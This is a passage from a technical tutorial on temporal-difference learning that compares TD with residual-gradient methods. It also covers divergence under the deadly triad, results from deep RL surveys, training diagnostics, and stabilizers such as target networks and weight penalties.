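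The value error can't be determined from data either, but the parameters that minimize it can. Suppose one environment has a single state that gives a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another has two identical-looking states, visited at random with equal probability, where one always gives 0 and the other always gives 2. With γ = 0, an estimate of 1 has a mean squared value error of 0 in the first environment and 1 in the second, but it is the best single estimate in both. The mean squared error against observed returns differs from the mean squared value error by a term that doesn't depend on the parameters, so minimizing one minimizes the other.

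The projected Bellman error is observable because it depends only on A, b and the average of φφᵀ, which are all computed from features and rewards.

This problem also arises outside toy examples, because almost any learner with limited features or an incomplete view of its environment will treat some distinct states as the same.

### What the one-way update protects

In A-presplit, nothing that happens after B gives a reason to value B at less than 1. B's estimate falls toward 3/4 only because of A, whose estimate is 1/2 because it has to cover two different states. The full gradient reduces the difference between the two estimates by moving both toward each other. TD uses the transition from A to B only to correct A's estimate, so unless the states share parameters, B's estimate changes only in response to what follows B.

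Scherrer describes a more general version of this. Suppose the learner can represent the values of some later states exactly but has only crude features for the states leading to them, and the later states never lead back. TD gets the later values exactly right. Minimizing the Bellman error makes them less accurate so that they agree better with the earlier ones. This can lead an agent to choose worse actions, because it chooses by comparing the values of the states it could go to next.

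In *An Experimental Comparison Between Temporal Difference and Residual Gradient*, Yin, Luo and colleagues (2022) looked for the same effect in neural networks. One of their tasks is a grid world with a goal worth +1, traps worth −1, a penalty of 0.01 per step and γ = 0.95. The environment is deterministic and the data contain every action from every non-terminal state, so neither the double-sampling problem nor unexplored actions can explain a failure. The residual gradient learned a bad policy from 38 of 80 random initializations, and TD from none.

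In one of the bad runs, the residual loss was around 10⁻⁹, whereas TD learned a good policy with a higher loss of around 10⁻⁵. In the bad run, the estimated value of the goal square had fallen to −1.26. Reaching the goal then appeared to be worth 1 + 0.95 × (−1.26), or about −0.2, which is also the discounted return from wandering forever with a reward of −0.01 per step. The estimates therefore satisfied the Bellman equations almost exactly, even though they made the goal look no better than anywhere else.

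Yin and colleagues also trained a network using only the term that the stop-gradient removes. The goal ended up with the lowest value on the grid and the traps with the highest. A network that the residual gradient had spoiled recovered a good policy when they continued training it with TD.

The experiment made this failure easier by letting the network assign any value to terminal squares, where the episode is over and the true future reward is zero. Standard TD code fixes those values at zero, which would have prevented this way of cancelling the reward. The count of 38 in 80 is therefore not a general failure rate for residual gradients. The weakness remains for any state that appears in the data only as a successor, because nothing else constrains its estimate.

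This gives some support to the idea of fitting beliefs to the world in one direction, which Demski called "directionality". B's estimate is closer to the evidence than A's, and evidence should flow from B to A. In A-presplit, the one-way rule also gives the right answer where the two-way rule doesn't. But B's estimate is itself a belief, and if it is wrong, TD will fit A to the mistake.

More importantly for safety, the stop-gradient blocks a path through the learner's own estimates, not through the environment. Both versions of the code treat the observed reward and next state as data, so neither gradient contains a term for how the learner's predictions might affect what happens next. Removing the stop-gradient makes the learner change its estimates of B and C, not steer the world toward B or C to make A's prediction come true. The A-split results are evidence about accurate prediction,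 and they give no direct reason to expect a stop-gradient to discourage an agent from influencing its surroundings.

### Does TD minimize nothing?

People sometimes summarize all this by saying that TD minimizes nothing. For a linear learner that's too strong. With C for the average of φφᵀ, the mean squared projected Bellman error is

(b − Aθ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (b − Aθ)

This loss is zero at the TD fixed point, but TD does not perform gradient descent on it. The direction of steepest descent is AᵀC⁻¹(b − Aθ), while TD moves along b − Aθ.

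The difference can be large enough that an update raises the loss, even on-policy and with a separate parameter for each state. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, and state 2 leads back to state 1 with probability 0.1 and otherwise to itself. The agent then spends 1/11 of its time in state 1. Suppose also that γ = 0.9 and that the current estimates have Bellman errors of 5 in state 1 and 1 in state 2. One expected TD step of size 0.1 raises the loss from 3.182 to 3.191. State 2 gets ten times as many updates, so its estimate rises faster than state 1's, which widens the gap between state 1's estimate and its target. Training still converges. A reviewer who plots the projected Bellman error should expect temporary increases like this one, though the error ought to approach zero if a linear learner converges.

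Schoknecht gives another loss that the TD fixed point minimizes. Both the TD and the residual solution minimize a squared distance to the true values, each with its own weighting of the errors. For TD, this weighted distance equals the squared length of the expected update, b − Aθ. The result is correct, but we learn little about TD in particular from it, because for any update rule, the squared length of the expected update is a loss that is zero exactly where the rule comes to rest.

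A projected Bellman error of zero also doesn't mean that the estimates are good. Scherrer decomposes the squared Bellman error into the squared projected error plus a remainder that the features can't represent. In the table for the three-state cycle, all of the 0.0642 at the TD fixed point is remainder. TD doesn't minimize the remainder, which can grow without limit when the data is off-policy.

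### Which solution is more accurate

In the three-state cycle, the residual solution is more accurate than TD's. Because the cycle is symmetric, the minimum of the Bellman error coincides with the best approximation, which has a mean squared value error of 0.0184, compared with 0.0237 for TD. The two don't coincide in general, but the example shows that TD can have the larger error even on-policy.

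Off-policy, the TD fixed point can be much less accurate than the residual solution. Scherrer analyses two states in which the first leads to the second and the second leads to itself. The learner has one parameter w, estimates the values as w and 2w, and updates both states equally often. Whatever the rewards, the residual solution is closer to the true values than the TD fixed point. At γ = 0.8, the residual solution's mean squared error is about 12 times the minimum, and the TD fixed point's is 145 times the minimum. As γ approaches 5/6, the TD fixed point grows without bound while its projected Bellman error stays at zero.

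To see how typical such cases are, Scherrer generated random chains of up to 30 states with random features and random sampling weights, then computed both solutions exactly. TD was more accurate in more than half of the problems for every combination of sizes, but the residual solution did better on average because TD's error was occasionally very large. Formulas for each method's worst-case error didn't help predict which would be more accurate unless there were nearly as many features as states. Because the simulation used exact solutions, it didn't test the difficulty the residual method has when it learns from samples.

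TD's advantage is clearer in experiments with neural networks and finite data. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) estimated the values of trained policies in five simulated robot tasks, all with deterministic dynamics. One method minimized the squared Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fits the network to targets from a frozen copy of itself, which makes it a semi-gradient method with a target network. In the table, "noise" is the probability that the data-collecting policy took a random action, and the same number sets the size of the disturbance added to its other actions. The value errors are fractions of the average true value.

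| Task and data | Bellman error, direct minimization | Value error, direct minimization | Bellman error, fitted Q-evaluation | Value error, fitted Q-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, on-policy | 0.96 | 0.03 | 38.96 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 144.04 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, on-policy | 1.11 | 0.06 | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 137.83 | 0.03 |

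On the noisy Humanoid data, direct minimization has a Bellman error 260 times smaller and a value error 23 times larger. Fujimoto and colleagues give two reasons why a low Bellman error doesn't ensure a low value error. One is that when all the estimates are off by the same amount, the error nearly cancels out of the Bellman error, as in Rawat and Rust's example, whereas estimates that are off by 1 in random directions leave an average Bellman error of about 1. With γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 can accompany an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

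The other reason is missing data, and it resembles the goal square in the grid world. Suppose all rewards are zero, and the data contain a step from one state to a second but no step from the second. Estimates of C for the first state and C/γ for the second then satisfy the Bellman equation for that step, for any C. Direct minimization can bring the error to zero by adjusting the second estimate. Fitted Q-evaluation can't adjust the target to reduce the error, so it depends on the network generalizing sensibly to the second state. Off-policy data nearly always have such gaps, because the policy under evaluation would take actions that the data don't contain.

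The Bellman error did better on-policy. Minimizing it directly was competitive, and among networks trained with the same algorithm, a lower Bellman error did go with a lower value error. But it failed as a way to compare networks trained by different algorithms, and the loss of fitted Q-evaluation was no better. Switching to a semi-gradient method therefore improves the estimates but does not give the reviewer a more trustworthy loss curve.

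*Is the Bellman residual a bad proxy?* (Geist, Piot and Pietquin, 2016) compares two ways of searching directly over policies, maximizing the average value and minimizing a Bellman residual, on randomly generated problems with 30 states. Minimizing the residual worked as well as maximizing the value only if the training states matched those an optimal policy would visit, which are seldom known in advance. This is evidence against the residual as a proxy for good behaviour. People sometimes cite it when comparing TD with minimizing the Bellman error, but the experiments didn't include TD.

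The conditions that hurt the residual method are often absent in economics, where researchers fit models of how people make decisions over time. Rawat and Rust describe minimizing the Bellman error in this setting as an ordinary regression. The model supplies the transition probabilities, so the method doesn't need a second sample, and the researcher chooses which states to evaluate, so the coverage can be complete. Adding the same constant to every value also does no harm if only the decisions matter, because the best action stays the same. They cite a 2025 result by Nguyen that uses this by subtracting the Bellman error at one reference state from the errors at all the others. The fit then ignores the overall level of the value function and captures its shape more accurately.

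## How to tell whether learning converges or diverges

A linear learner can have a perfectly good TD fixed point and still move away from it. To see when this happens, subtract θ* from both sides of the expected update θ ← θ + α(b − Aθ). This leaves a rule for the error:

θ − θ* ← (I − αA)(θ − θ*)

Along an eigenvector of A with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the error by 1 − αλ, and the squared size of that factor is

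|1 − αλ|² = 1 − 2α Re(λ) + α²|λ|²

When α is small, the middle term determines whether the error shrinks or grows. If every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, the error shrinks in every direction for small enough α. If any eigenvalue has a negative real part, the error grows in some direction for every positive α, and lowering α only slows the divergence.

With `A` estimated as for least-squares TD, the test takes one more line:

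```
stable = min(real(eigvals(A))) > 0
```

The average in `A` has to weight states by how often training will sample them, while the next-state features have to come from states reached under the policy whose values we want. Rewards don't appear in `A` because they only affect `b`. This is why most of the classic examples of divergence have no rewards. The correct value of every state is then zero, so it is easy to see the estimates move away from zero.

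### Why on-policy sampling guarantees convergence

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that linear TD passes this test whenever the learner samples states as often as the policy visits them. Take any parameter vector x, let v = Φx be the values it produces, and let ‖v‖² be the average of v(s)² over the sampled states. Then

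xᵀAx = ‖v‖² − γ Σₛ d(s) v(s) (Pv)(s)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum is at most ‖v‖ ‖Pv‖. Each entry of Pv is an average of v over possible next states, and the square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. So ‖Pv‖² is at most the average of v² over next states. On-policy, next states have the same distribution as current states, so that average is just ‖v‖² again. Therefore

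xᵀAx ≥ (1 − γ)‖v‖²

If the features are linearly independent, this is positive for every nonzero x, so every eigenvalue of the matrix has a positive real part.

The full theorem covers learning from samples. It assumes one endless run through an environment where every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that step sizes shrink on a preset schedule, slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. Under these assumptions, the parameters converge with probability 1. With a constant step size, the usual choice in practice, they keep fluctuating around the fixed point.

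The proof fails off-policy at the step that equates the two distributions. A state can appear often as a successor but get few updates of its own, so its errors feed into many targets and training seldom corrects them. *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, a shorter version of the work by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, adds a converse. For any sampling distribution that differs from the policy's own, TD diverges for some environment and some linear features if γ is close enough to 1. So no off-policy distribution guarantees convergence on every task, although many do on a particular task.

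### The smallest example

Scherrer's two states, with estimated values w and 2w, are also the smallest example of divergence. The first state always leads to the second. Suppose every reward is zero, so the estimates are exact when w = 0.

Suppose the learner updates only the first state. The TD error is 2γw − w, and the update is

w ← [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

If γ exceeds 1/2, the factor is greater than 1 for any positive α. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, w grows from 10 to 10.8 after one update and to about 22,000 after 100. Each update raises w to bring the first estimate closer to its target, but this raises the target by 1.8 times as much. Sutton and Barto describe this as a promise of future reward that never has to be kept, because the learner never updates the state that should deliver the reward.

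Now let it update the second state too. From there the episode ends with probability ε and otherwise stays put. That state contributes 2 × [2 − 2γ(1 − ε)] to A, and the first contributes 1 − 2γ. With equal sampling,

A = ½[(1 − 2γ) + 4 − 4γ(1 − ε)] = ½[5 − γ(6 − 4ε)]

so TD converges when γ < 5/(6 − 4ε). If the episode never ends, the limit is 5/6. This is the value at which the fixed point blew up in Scherrer's version of the example, because A is zero there. Above 5/6 the fixed point exists again, and least-squares TD will happily compute it, but step-by-step TD runs away from it. If ε is at least 1/4, equal sampling is safe for every γ below 1.

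With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the outcome depends on where the updates go:

| Updates go to | A | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First state only | −0.80 | Diverges |
| Both states equally | −0.02 | Diverges slowly |
| States as visited (1 to 10) | 0.62 | Converges |
| Second state only | 0.76 | Converges |

At α = 0.1, the estimates in the second row take about 350 updates to double, so divergence could easily go unnoticed in a short trial run. Learning in the last row is off-policy and converges faster than with on-policy sampling. Asadi and colleagues explain such cases by comparing how strongly the update responds to the target's parameters with how strongly it responds to the parameters being adjusted. By their general formula, the limit for this case is 48.7 percent of updates on the first state, whereas following the policy itself puts 9.1 percent there.

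Fitting the targets perfectly before recomputing them doesn't prevent divergence. Each exact fit multiplies w by γ(6 − 4ε)/5, which exceeds 1 under the same condition as before.

The residual gradient does converge here. When it updates only the first state, its loss is ½(1 − 2γ)²w², and the update is

w ← [1 − α(2γ − 1)²] w

At γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each full-gradient update multiplies w by 0.936. The update lowers w because the full gradient includes the target's response to w, which is larger than the prediction's. The stop-gradient removes this term, which would have prevented the divergence. At exactly γ = 1/2, every w gives zero error on this transition, so w doesn't change.

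### Baird's seven states and the deadly triad

One might object that the two-state example never gives the learner enough parameters. Baird's counterexample, which Sutton and Barto set out in full, has seven states and eight parameters:

- The estimate for state i, from 1 to 6, is 2wᵢ + w₈. The estimate for state 7 is w₇ + 2w₈.
- A "dashed" action leads to one of the first six states at random. A "solid" action leads to state 7.
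- The behaviour policy, which collects the data, picks dashed with probability 6/7 and solid with probability 1/7, so it visits all seven states equally often.
- The target policy, whose values the learner estimates, always picks solid.
- All rewards are zero, γ = 0.99, the step size is 0.01, and the starting weights are (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 10, 1).

The features are linearly independent, and many weight vectors give the right answer, including all zeros. The weights still go to infinity.

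The example also diverges when Sutton and Barto use exact expected updates, applied to all seven states at once, so noise is not the cause. In this case, A has eigenvalues of −0.239 and −0.022, five at 0.571, and one at zero because eight parameters describe only seven values. Over 1,000 sweeps, the estimates grow from 3 to about 560 for the first six states and from 12 to about 680 for state 7.

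Reweighting the actions doesn't prevent divergence either. An off-policy learner can ignore dashed actions and multiply the updates from solid ones by 7, which makes its targets correct for the target policy. *Off-policy methods with approximation*, a set of lecture slides, calls this the easy half of off-policy learning. The hard half is correcting how often each state is updated. Here the first six states get 6/7 of the updates, while the target policy would spend its time in state 7. Training on the target policy's own state distribution removes the divergence.

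Sutton and Barto's name for the dangerous combination is the "deadly triad":

- function approximation, where an update to one state changes the estimates of others
- bootstrapping
- off-policy training

In the two-state example, removing any one of the three parts of the triad is enough to prevent divergence. With a separate parameter per state, raising the first estimate wouldn't move its target. With complete returns as targets, the target would be zero. With on-policy data, the second state would get ten updates for each one to the first. Combining all three can cause divergence but doesn't always, since the last row of the table contains all three and converges. The risk applies to semi-gradient updates in particular, as the residual gradient shows.

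### A nonlinear learner can diverge on-policy

Any two members of the triad can be combined without divergence if the learner is linear, a condition the slides leave out. With a nonlinear function, even on-policy TD can diverge, as Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed with an example.

Three states form a one-way cycle. At each step the agent stays where it is or moves to the next state, with probability 1/2 each, and again there are no rewards. A single parameter θ controls all three estimates. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy define the curve by a differential equation, whose matrix *Bayesian Bellman Operators* (2021) writes out. *Non-Asymptotic Analysis for Two Time-scale TDC with General Smooth Function Approximation* (2021) uses an explicit formula of this form:

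V(θ) = e^(κθ) [a cos(0.866 θ) + b sin(0.866 θ)]

In the original construction, a and b are perpendicular three-dimensional vectors of equal length, the entries of each sum to zero, and κ is a small positive constant. As θ increases, V(θ) spirals slowly outward around the origin, tracing out the possible estimates. The correct values are all zero, so they lie at the centre of the spiral, which the curve approaches as θ goes to minus infinity.

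Computing the TD targets shortens V by a factor of γ/2 and turns it by 60 degrees, in the direction in which the spiral winds outward. A learner with three free parameters would move straight toward the target and end up at zero. This one can only move along the curve, where almost all motion is rotation. It follows the turn and gets carried outward. The expected change in θ is proportional to

[0.375γ − κ(1 − γ/4)] ‖V‖²

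With γ = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, the bracket is 0.26, so θ grows from any starting point. It grows faster as the estimates get larger. The curve has no fixed point, so the eigenvalue test cannot be applied.

The first term in the bracket comes from the rotation. If the agent moves both ways around the cycle with equal probability, that term disappears and the estimates shrink to zero. *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning* (2019) makes the same point about reversible environments. This is consistent with Ollivier's theorem that TD is true gradient descent in such environments.

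Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called their function somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could diverge in this way. The example still matters to a reviewer because training only on-policy, though reassuring, guarantees convergence only for linear features and not for a neural network.

### When the policy changes with the values

The analysis so far assumes the policy is fixed. Agents usually act on their current estimates, so each update can change the policy, which can change A, b and the fixed point.

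Even in a one-step task, an agent can keep switching between policies. In this example, the two actions, left and right, both give a reward of −1. A single weight w gives the estimate w for left and −w for right, and the agent picks the action with the higher estimate. While w is positive, the agent goes left, receives −1, and the update pushes w down toward −1. Once w is negative, the agent goes right, and the update pushes w up toward 1. Learning is stable for either policy alone (A = 1), but at each policy's fixed point the other action has the higher estimate, so the agent never stops switching.

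Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that two popular linear algorithms, SARSA(0) and V(0), can do no worse than oscillate in this way. SARSA(0) applies TD to the values of actions under the agent's current policy, and the backgammon program TD-Gammon used V(0). With either algorithm, the weights may never settle, but they stay in a bounded region. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the policies an agent alternates between can differ greatly in quality.

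Other algorithms lack even this guarantee. *The divergence of reinforcement learning algorithms with value iteration and function approximation* constructs a simple problem on which many algorithms diverge while the agent acts greedily on its own estimates. Q-learning's target uses the highest-valued action in the next state. Sutton and Barto knew of no case where Q-learning diverges when the agent also acts greedily apart from occasional random actions, but they knew of no proof that it never does.

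### How often deep networks diverge

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, ran the first large survey. They trained variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), which applies Q-learning to a neural network using stored past transitions, on 57 Atari games. With 336 settings per game and three runs each, that makes about 57,000 runs of roughly 20 million frames. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − γ) = 100. They called any estimate beyond 100 "soft divergence".

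No run diverged without bound, in the sense of overflowing the computer's number format. Soft divergence was common. It occurred in 61 percent of runs with plain Q-learning, and much less often when the target came from a delayed copy of the network. Each member of the triad could be turned up or down:

- Less bootstrapping helped a lot. Plain Q-learning diverged softly in 94 percent of runs when it bootstrapped after one step, and in 21 percent when it first added up ten real rewards.
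- Sampling transitions with large errors more often, which moves the data further off-policy, raised the rate from 52 to 77 percent.
- Larger networks made it worse, 67 percent against 53 for small ones. The survey had predicted the opposite, on the theory that a flexible network behaves more like a table with one entry per state.

Estimates often shot past a million and then came back below 100. The two-state example does the same with a small change: if the values are w(1 + u) and w(2 + u), and the learner also adjusts u, the estimates grow very large and then return to zero. A network can also change its features, so instability under the current features needn't be permanent. Runs with soft divergence tended to score worse, though some with estimates near 1,000 played reasonably well, presumably because the actions were still ranked correctly.

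These agents date from 2018. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent measurements from 612 runs on simulated robots. Most runs used soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a value network, the critic, alongside a policy. The setup was a deliberate stress test, with layers 2,048 units wide, no normalization, and between 2 and 16 updates per environment step. An automatic check stopped a run when the critic's loss passed 10⁸, its average estimate passed 10⁶ in absolute value, or either was no longer finite.

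| Task | Layer width | Updates per step | Length in steps | Runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,048 | 4 | 80,000 | 31 of 64 |
| Ant | 2,048 | 4 | 80,000 | 11 of 32 |
| HalfCheetah, Hopper and Humanoid | 2,048 | 4 | 80,000 | 0 of 40 |
| Walker2d | 2,048 | 16 | 30,000 | 10 of 10 |
| Walker2d | 256 | 16 | 40,000 | 0 of 24 |

The narrow networks also used smaller batches, so the last two rows don't isolate width as the cause. All of these agents used slowly updated target networks, so using such networks doesn't by itself rule out divergence.

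The two surveys' rates aren't comparable, because the guard allows estimates far above the level that van Hasselt and colleagues counted as soft divergence. In all 64 Walker2d runs in the first row, estimates passed 10,000 at some point, although the median run's best return was 449. About half of these runs diverged by the guard's standard, but all of them did if divergence means exceeding plausible values, so a quoted divergence rate should include its threshold.

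### What to monitor

For a network with a linear output layer, the eigenvalue test can run during training, with the last hidden layer's activations as `phi`. It shows only whether the output weights would diverge under plain gradient steps if the hidden layers and the policy stayed fixed. An optimizer such as Adam rescales each parameter separately, which can change the sign of an eigenvalue's real part. A stricter check is whether the symmetric matrix A + Aᵀ has only positive eigenvalues. If it does, no fixed positive rescaling of the parameters can destabilize the output layer. On-policy data with independent features always pass this check, up to sampling error.

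*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) extends the idea to the whole network, including the hidden layers. It approximates one update as linear and checks whether the update is a contraction, meaning that it always reduces the largest difference between two sets of estimates. Because the approximation is only first-order, it describes the next small update more accurately than a long series of updates.

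The easiest check is to compare the estimates with the largest possible return, which is the largest reward divided by 1 − γ. Estimates above this bound must be wrong, but they won't necessarily keep growing. Bu and colleagues continued four unstopped Ant runs to 200,000 steps, and in all four the estimates peaked between about 8,000 and 70,000 and then fell more than tenfold. Estimates can also be badly wrong while staying well below the bound.

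Growth gives earlier warning than size. Bu and colleagues measured several signs at step 15,000, when the estimates of the Walker2d runs that the guard would later stop still had a median 122-fold to grow. The table gives the probability that each sign ranks a run that the guard will stop above one that it won't, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Sign at step 15,000 | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of log estimates | 0.78 | 0.98 |
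| Size of log estimates | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Fall in the rank of the critic's features | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Share of inactive units | 0.38 | 0.37 |

Growth and size give nearly the same information here because the runs start at nearly the same size. No single threshold for either works in every setting. Stopping runs by growth rate, with a cutoff fitted on other Walker2d runs, caught 22 of the 31 failures and wrongly stopped 6 of the other 33 runs. Extending the early growth as a straight line predicted failure a median of 32,000 steps too soon, because the growth is not linear. For TD3, a related algorithm, the forecast was no better than chance.

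Practitioners often watch for inactive ("dormant") units, but the table shows that these did not predict failure. In HalfCheetah, more than three quarters of the critic's units went inactive, yet the guard didn't stop any runs, and at 16 updates per step the return was still rising at 60,000 steps. The rank of the features, roughly the number of independent directions they use, did predict failure. But measuring it requires an extra computation, it tended to change slightly after the estimates did, and it also drops initially in runs that never fail.

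The critic's loss triggered 155 of the guard's 157 stops, so it is a reliable sign that a run has already failed. In a subset of runs with finer logging, the estimates began climbing a median of about 6,300 steps earlier.

People look at the agent's score more than any other curve, but it can show no sign of divergence. The Walker2d runs that the guard stopped had a slightly higher median best return than the others, 486 against 424. Only one of the 64 runs ended with its average return below half of its own best.

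## Choosing a stabilizer: what target networks, regularization and true-gradient methods change

When the eigenvalue test fails or a network's estimates start to climb, a stabilizer can change both whether learning converges and what it converges to. The second effect gets less attention because it is usually harder to notice than divergence.

One small problem is enough to compare the remedies. Take the two states with estimates w and 2w, update only the first, and set γ = 0.99. This time the step out of the first state pays a reward r and nothing pays afterwards, so the true values are r and 0. TD then follows

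w ← w + α(r + 1.98w − w)

The TD fixed point is −r/0.98, or about −1.02r. Plain TD moves away from this point, which would be a poor answer anyway because it has the wrong sign.

### Target networks

A target network splits training into an inner and an outer loop. The inner loop takes K gradient steps toward targets from a frozen copy of the parameters, and the outer loop then refreshes the copy:

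```
for t in range(T):
    w = theta                      # start from the frozen copy
    for k in range(K):
        delta = r + gamma * v(s_next, theta) - v(s, w)
        w = w + alpha * delta * grad_v(s, w)
    theta = w                      # refresh
```

As before, K = 1 gives TD(0), and a large K approaches the exact fit of fitted value iteration. Such code may not contain a `stop_gradient` call. The target depends on `theta` and the program differentiates with respect to `w`, so no gradient reaches the target even without one.

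For a linear learner, one whole pass through the inner loop has a compact form, which van der Werf, Rozada and Marques (2026), in *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping*, take from earlier work:

θ ← θ + P(b − Aθ), with P = α[I + (I − αC) + … + (I − αC)ᴷ⁻¹]

C is again the average of φφᵀ. If the inner steps are small enough for the regression to converge, P is invertible. A refresh then leaves θ unchanged only at the TD fixed point, where b − Aθ = 0, for every K. The schedule affects only P, so it can change the path θ takes without moving the fixed point.

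The same holds for a neural network. The inner loop is ordinary gradient descent on a fixed loss, and small steps always lower that loss unless its gradient is zero. So w can end the loop where it began only if the gradient was zero at the start. Exact fitting is an exception because it can jump out of a local minimum where gradient steps would stay. Many systems instead update the copy a little at every step, as a moving average. That copy stops changing only when it equals the trained parameters, so the same condition applies. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, adds that convergence to the true values requires more, including a function class that can represent them.

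Whether learning converges is a messier matter. In the test problem, with r = 0 and α = 0.1, ten ordinary TD steps multiply w by 1.098¹⁰, or about 2.55. With K = 10, the target stays at 1.98 times the old estimate while w covers 65 percent of the distance to it, so the same ten steps multiply w by 1.64. In general a refresh multiplies w by

1 + (2γ − 1)(1 − (1 − α)ᴷ)

This exceeds 1 for every K if γ is above 1/2, so no refresh schedule prevents divergence. A moving average doesn't prevent it either. If the copy moves 0.5 percent of the way toward w at each step, the estimate doubles about every 155 steps instead of every 7. That may be slow enough for a short training run, but Bu and colleagues' robot agents all used slowly updated targets, and many of them still diverged.

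In other problems, the refresh schedule determines whether learning converges. Suppose two states have estimates x and y/2, and lead to states that the learner never updates, whose discounted estimates are 2x + 2y and −(x + y). All rewards are zero. Plain TD spirals outward at any step size. Fitting the frozen targets exactly replaces x by 2x + 2y and y by −2x − 2y. These new values sum to zero, so the next exact fit sets both parameters to zero. If each inner step applies both states' updates with α = 0.1, learning diverges with 22 or fewer steps between refreshes and converges with 23 or more.

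The opposite happens if we change one sign in the test problem, so that the estimates are w and −2w. Plain TD now multiplies w by 0.70 at each step and converges quickly. With K = 10, each refresh multiplies w by −0.94, so w barely converges. With K = 11, the factor is −1.04, so adding the target network makes a stable learner diverge.

A designer should therefore test the schedule that training will actually use, which is easy for a linear learner or a network's output layer under plain gradient steps:

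```
P = sum(alpha * matrix_power(I - alpha * C, k) for k in range(K))
stable = max(abs(eigvals(I - P @ A))) < 1
```

### The two forces

Asadi and colleagues prove a convergence theorem that covers every K at once. It uses their function H(θ, w), the squared error of predictions from w against targets from θ, and compares two numbers:

- F_w, the optimization force, is the least curvature of H in w. It measures how firmly a fixed target pulls w toward its best fit.
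- F_θ, the target force, is the most that the gradient in w can change per unit of change in θ.

If F_θ < F_w, and the step size is 1/L, where L bounds the curvature of H in w from above, the parameters converge to the TD fixed point. Lee and He had shown only that learning with K > 1 ends up near it. Each refresh multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most σ, where

σ² = (1 − κ)ᴷ(1 − u²) + u², with u = F_θ/F_w and κ = F_w/L

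A longer freeze can slow guaranteed progress per gradient step, although people often assume it is the safer choice. With u = 0.9 and κ = 0.1, ten gradient steps reduce the guaranteed error to 0.91 of its starting value if the copy refreshes every step, and to 0.94 if it refreshes once at the end. Van der Werf and colleagues found the same ordering in a two-state simulation with K between 1 and 5, averaged over 20,000 runs. Larger K gave more progress per refresh but slightly less per sample.

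In the test problem F_w is 1 and F_θ is 1.98, so the theorem rightly gives no guarantee. But it also gives none in many safe cases. One is the earlier on-policy chain, where state 1 leads to state 2, state 2 returns with probability 0.1, and each state has its own parameter. TD provably converges on this chain, yet with γ = 0.9, F_θ is 0.745 and F_w is only 0.091, because the learner rarely visits state 1 and the curvature in that direction is small. Failing the condition, even by a factor of eight, is therefore not evidence of divergence. For linear learners the eigenvalue test is exact and takes no more computation, so the theorem is mainly useful for explaining why a remedy works.

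### Regularization

The theorem suggests an obvious remedy, which is to increase F_w. A penalty of (η/2)w² on the loss does this by adding η to the curvature. In the test problem the update becomes

w ← w + α(r + 1.98w − w − ηw)

and the resting point becomes r/(η − 0.98). With η = 1.2 the optimization force is 2.2, which beats the target force of 1.98, and learning converges. But it converges to about 4.5r, while the fixed point without the penalty was −1.02r and the true value is r. The penalty made learning stable by changing the answer.

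| Penalty η | Resting point | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.02r | No |
| 0.5 | −2.08r | No |
| 1 | 50r | Yes |
| 1.2 | 4.5r | Yes |
| 1.98 | r | Yes |
| 10 | 0.11r | Yes |

A large weight penalty shrinks estimates toward zero, as people usually expect, but a penalty just strong enough to stabilize learning pushes them away from zero here. It brings the coefficient of w close to zero, and the resting point is calculated by dividing by that coefficient. The estimate matches the true value at η = 1.98 only because the penalty happens to cancel the bootstrapped term exactly in this problem, and nobody could have picked that number without already knowing the answer.

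With several parameters, the penalty replaces A by A + ηI, which adds η to every eigenvalue. Plain gradient steps become stable once η exceeds the size of the most negative real part, and the new resting point is `solve(A + eta * I, b)`. Comparing that with the solution for η = 0 shows how far the penalty moved the answer. Baird's counterexample can't show this shift because all its rewards are zero, so the correct weights are zero with or without a penalty. In that example, any η above 0.239 seems to fix the instability with no drawback.

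The penalty is often set in the optimizer rather than in the loss, because AdamW, a very common optimizer, applies weight decay by default. A small decay can shift the resting point without stabilizing it, as in the test problem with plain gradient steps, where η = 0.01 moves the resting point to −1.03r.

Several convergence proofs for target networks also rely on regularization. *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network* (Zhang, Yao and Whiteson, 2021) combines a ridge penalty like the one above with a slowly moving target network, kept within bounds by projection. It proves that linear off-policy learning converges, but to a regularized TD fixed point. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (Fellows, Smith and Whiteson, 2023) analyses nonlinear TD with a periodically refreshed target network through its Jacobian. According to van der Werf and colleagues, its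 bound assumes sampling noise of limited variance and typically requires regularization as well. When someone cites a theorem that target networks stabilize off-policy learning, it's worth checking whether the proof relies on a penalty and whether the system under review has one.

### GTD2 and TDC

Gradient-TD methods descend the mean squared projected Bellman error, which is zero at the TD fixed point. They therefore have the same solution as TD, but because they minimize a real loss, they can be stable where TD isn't.

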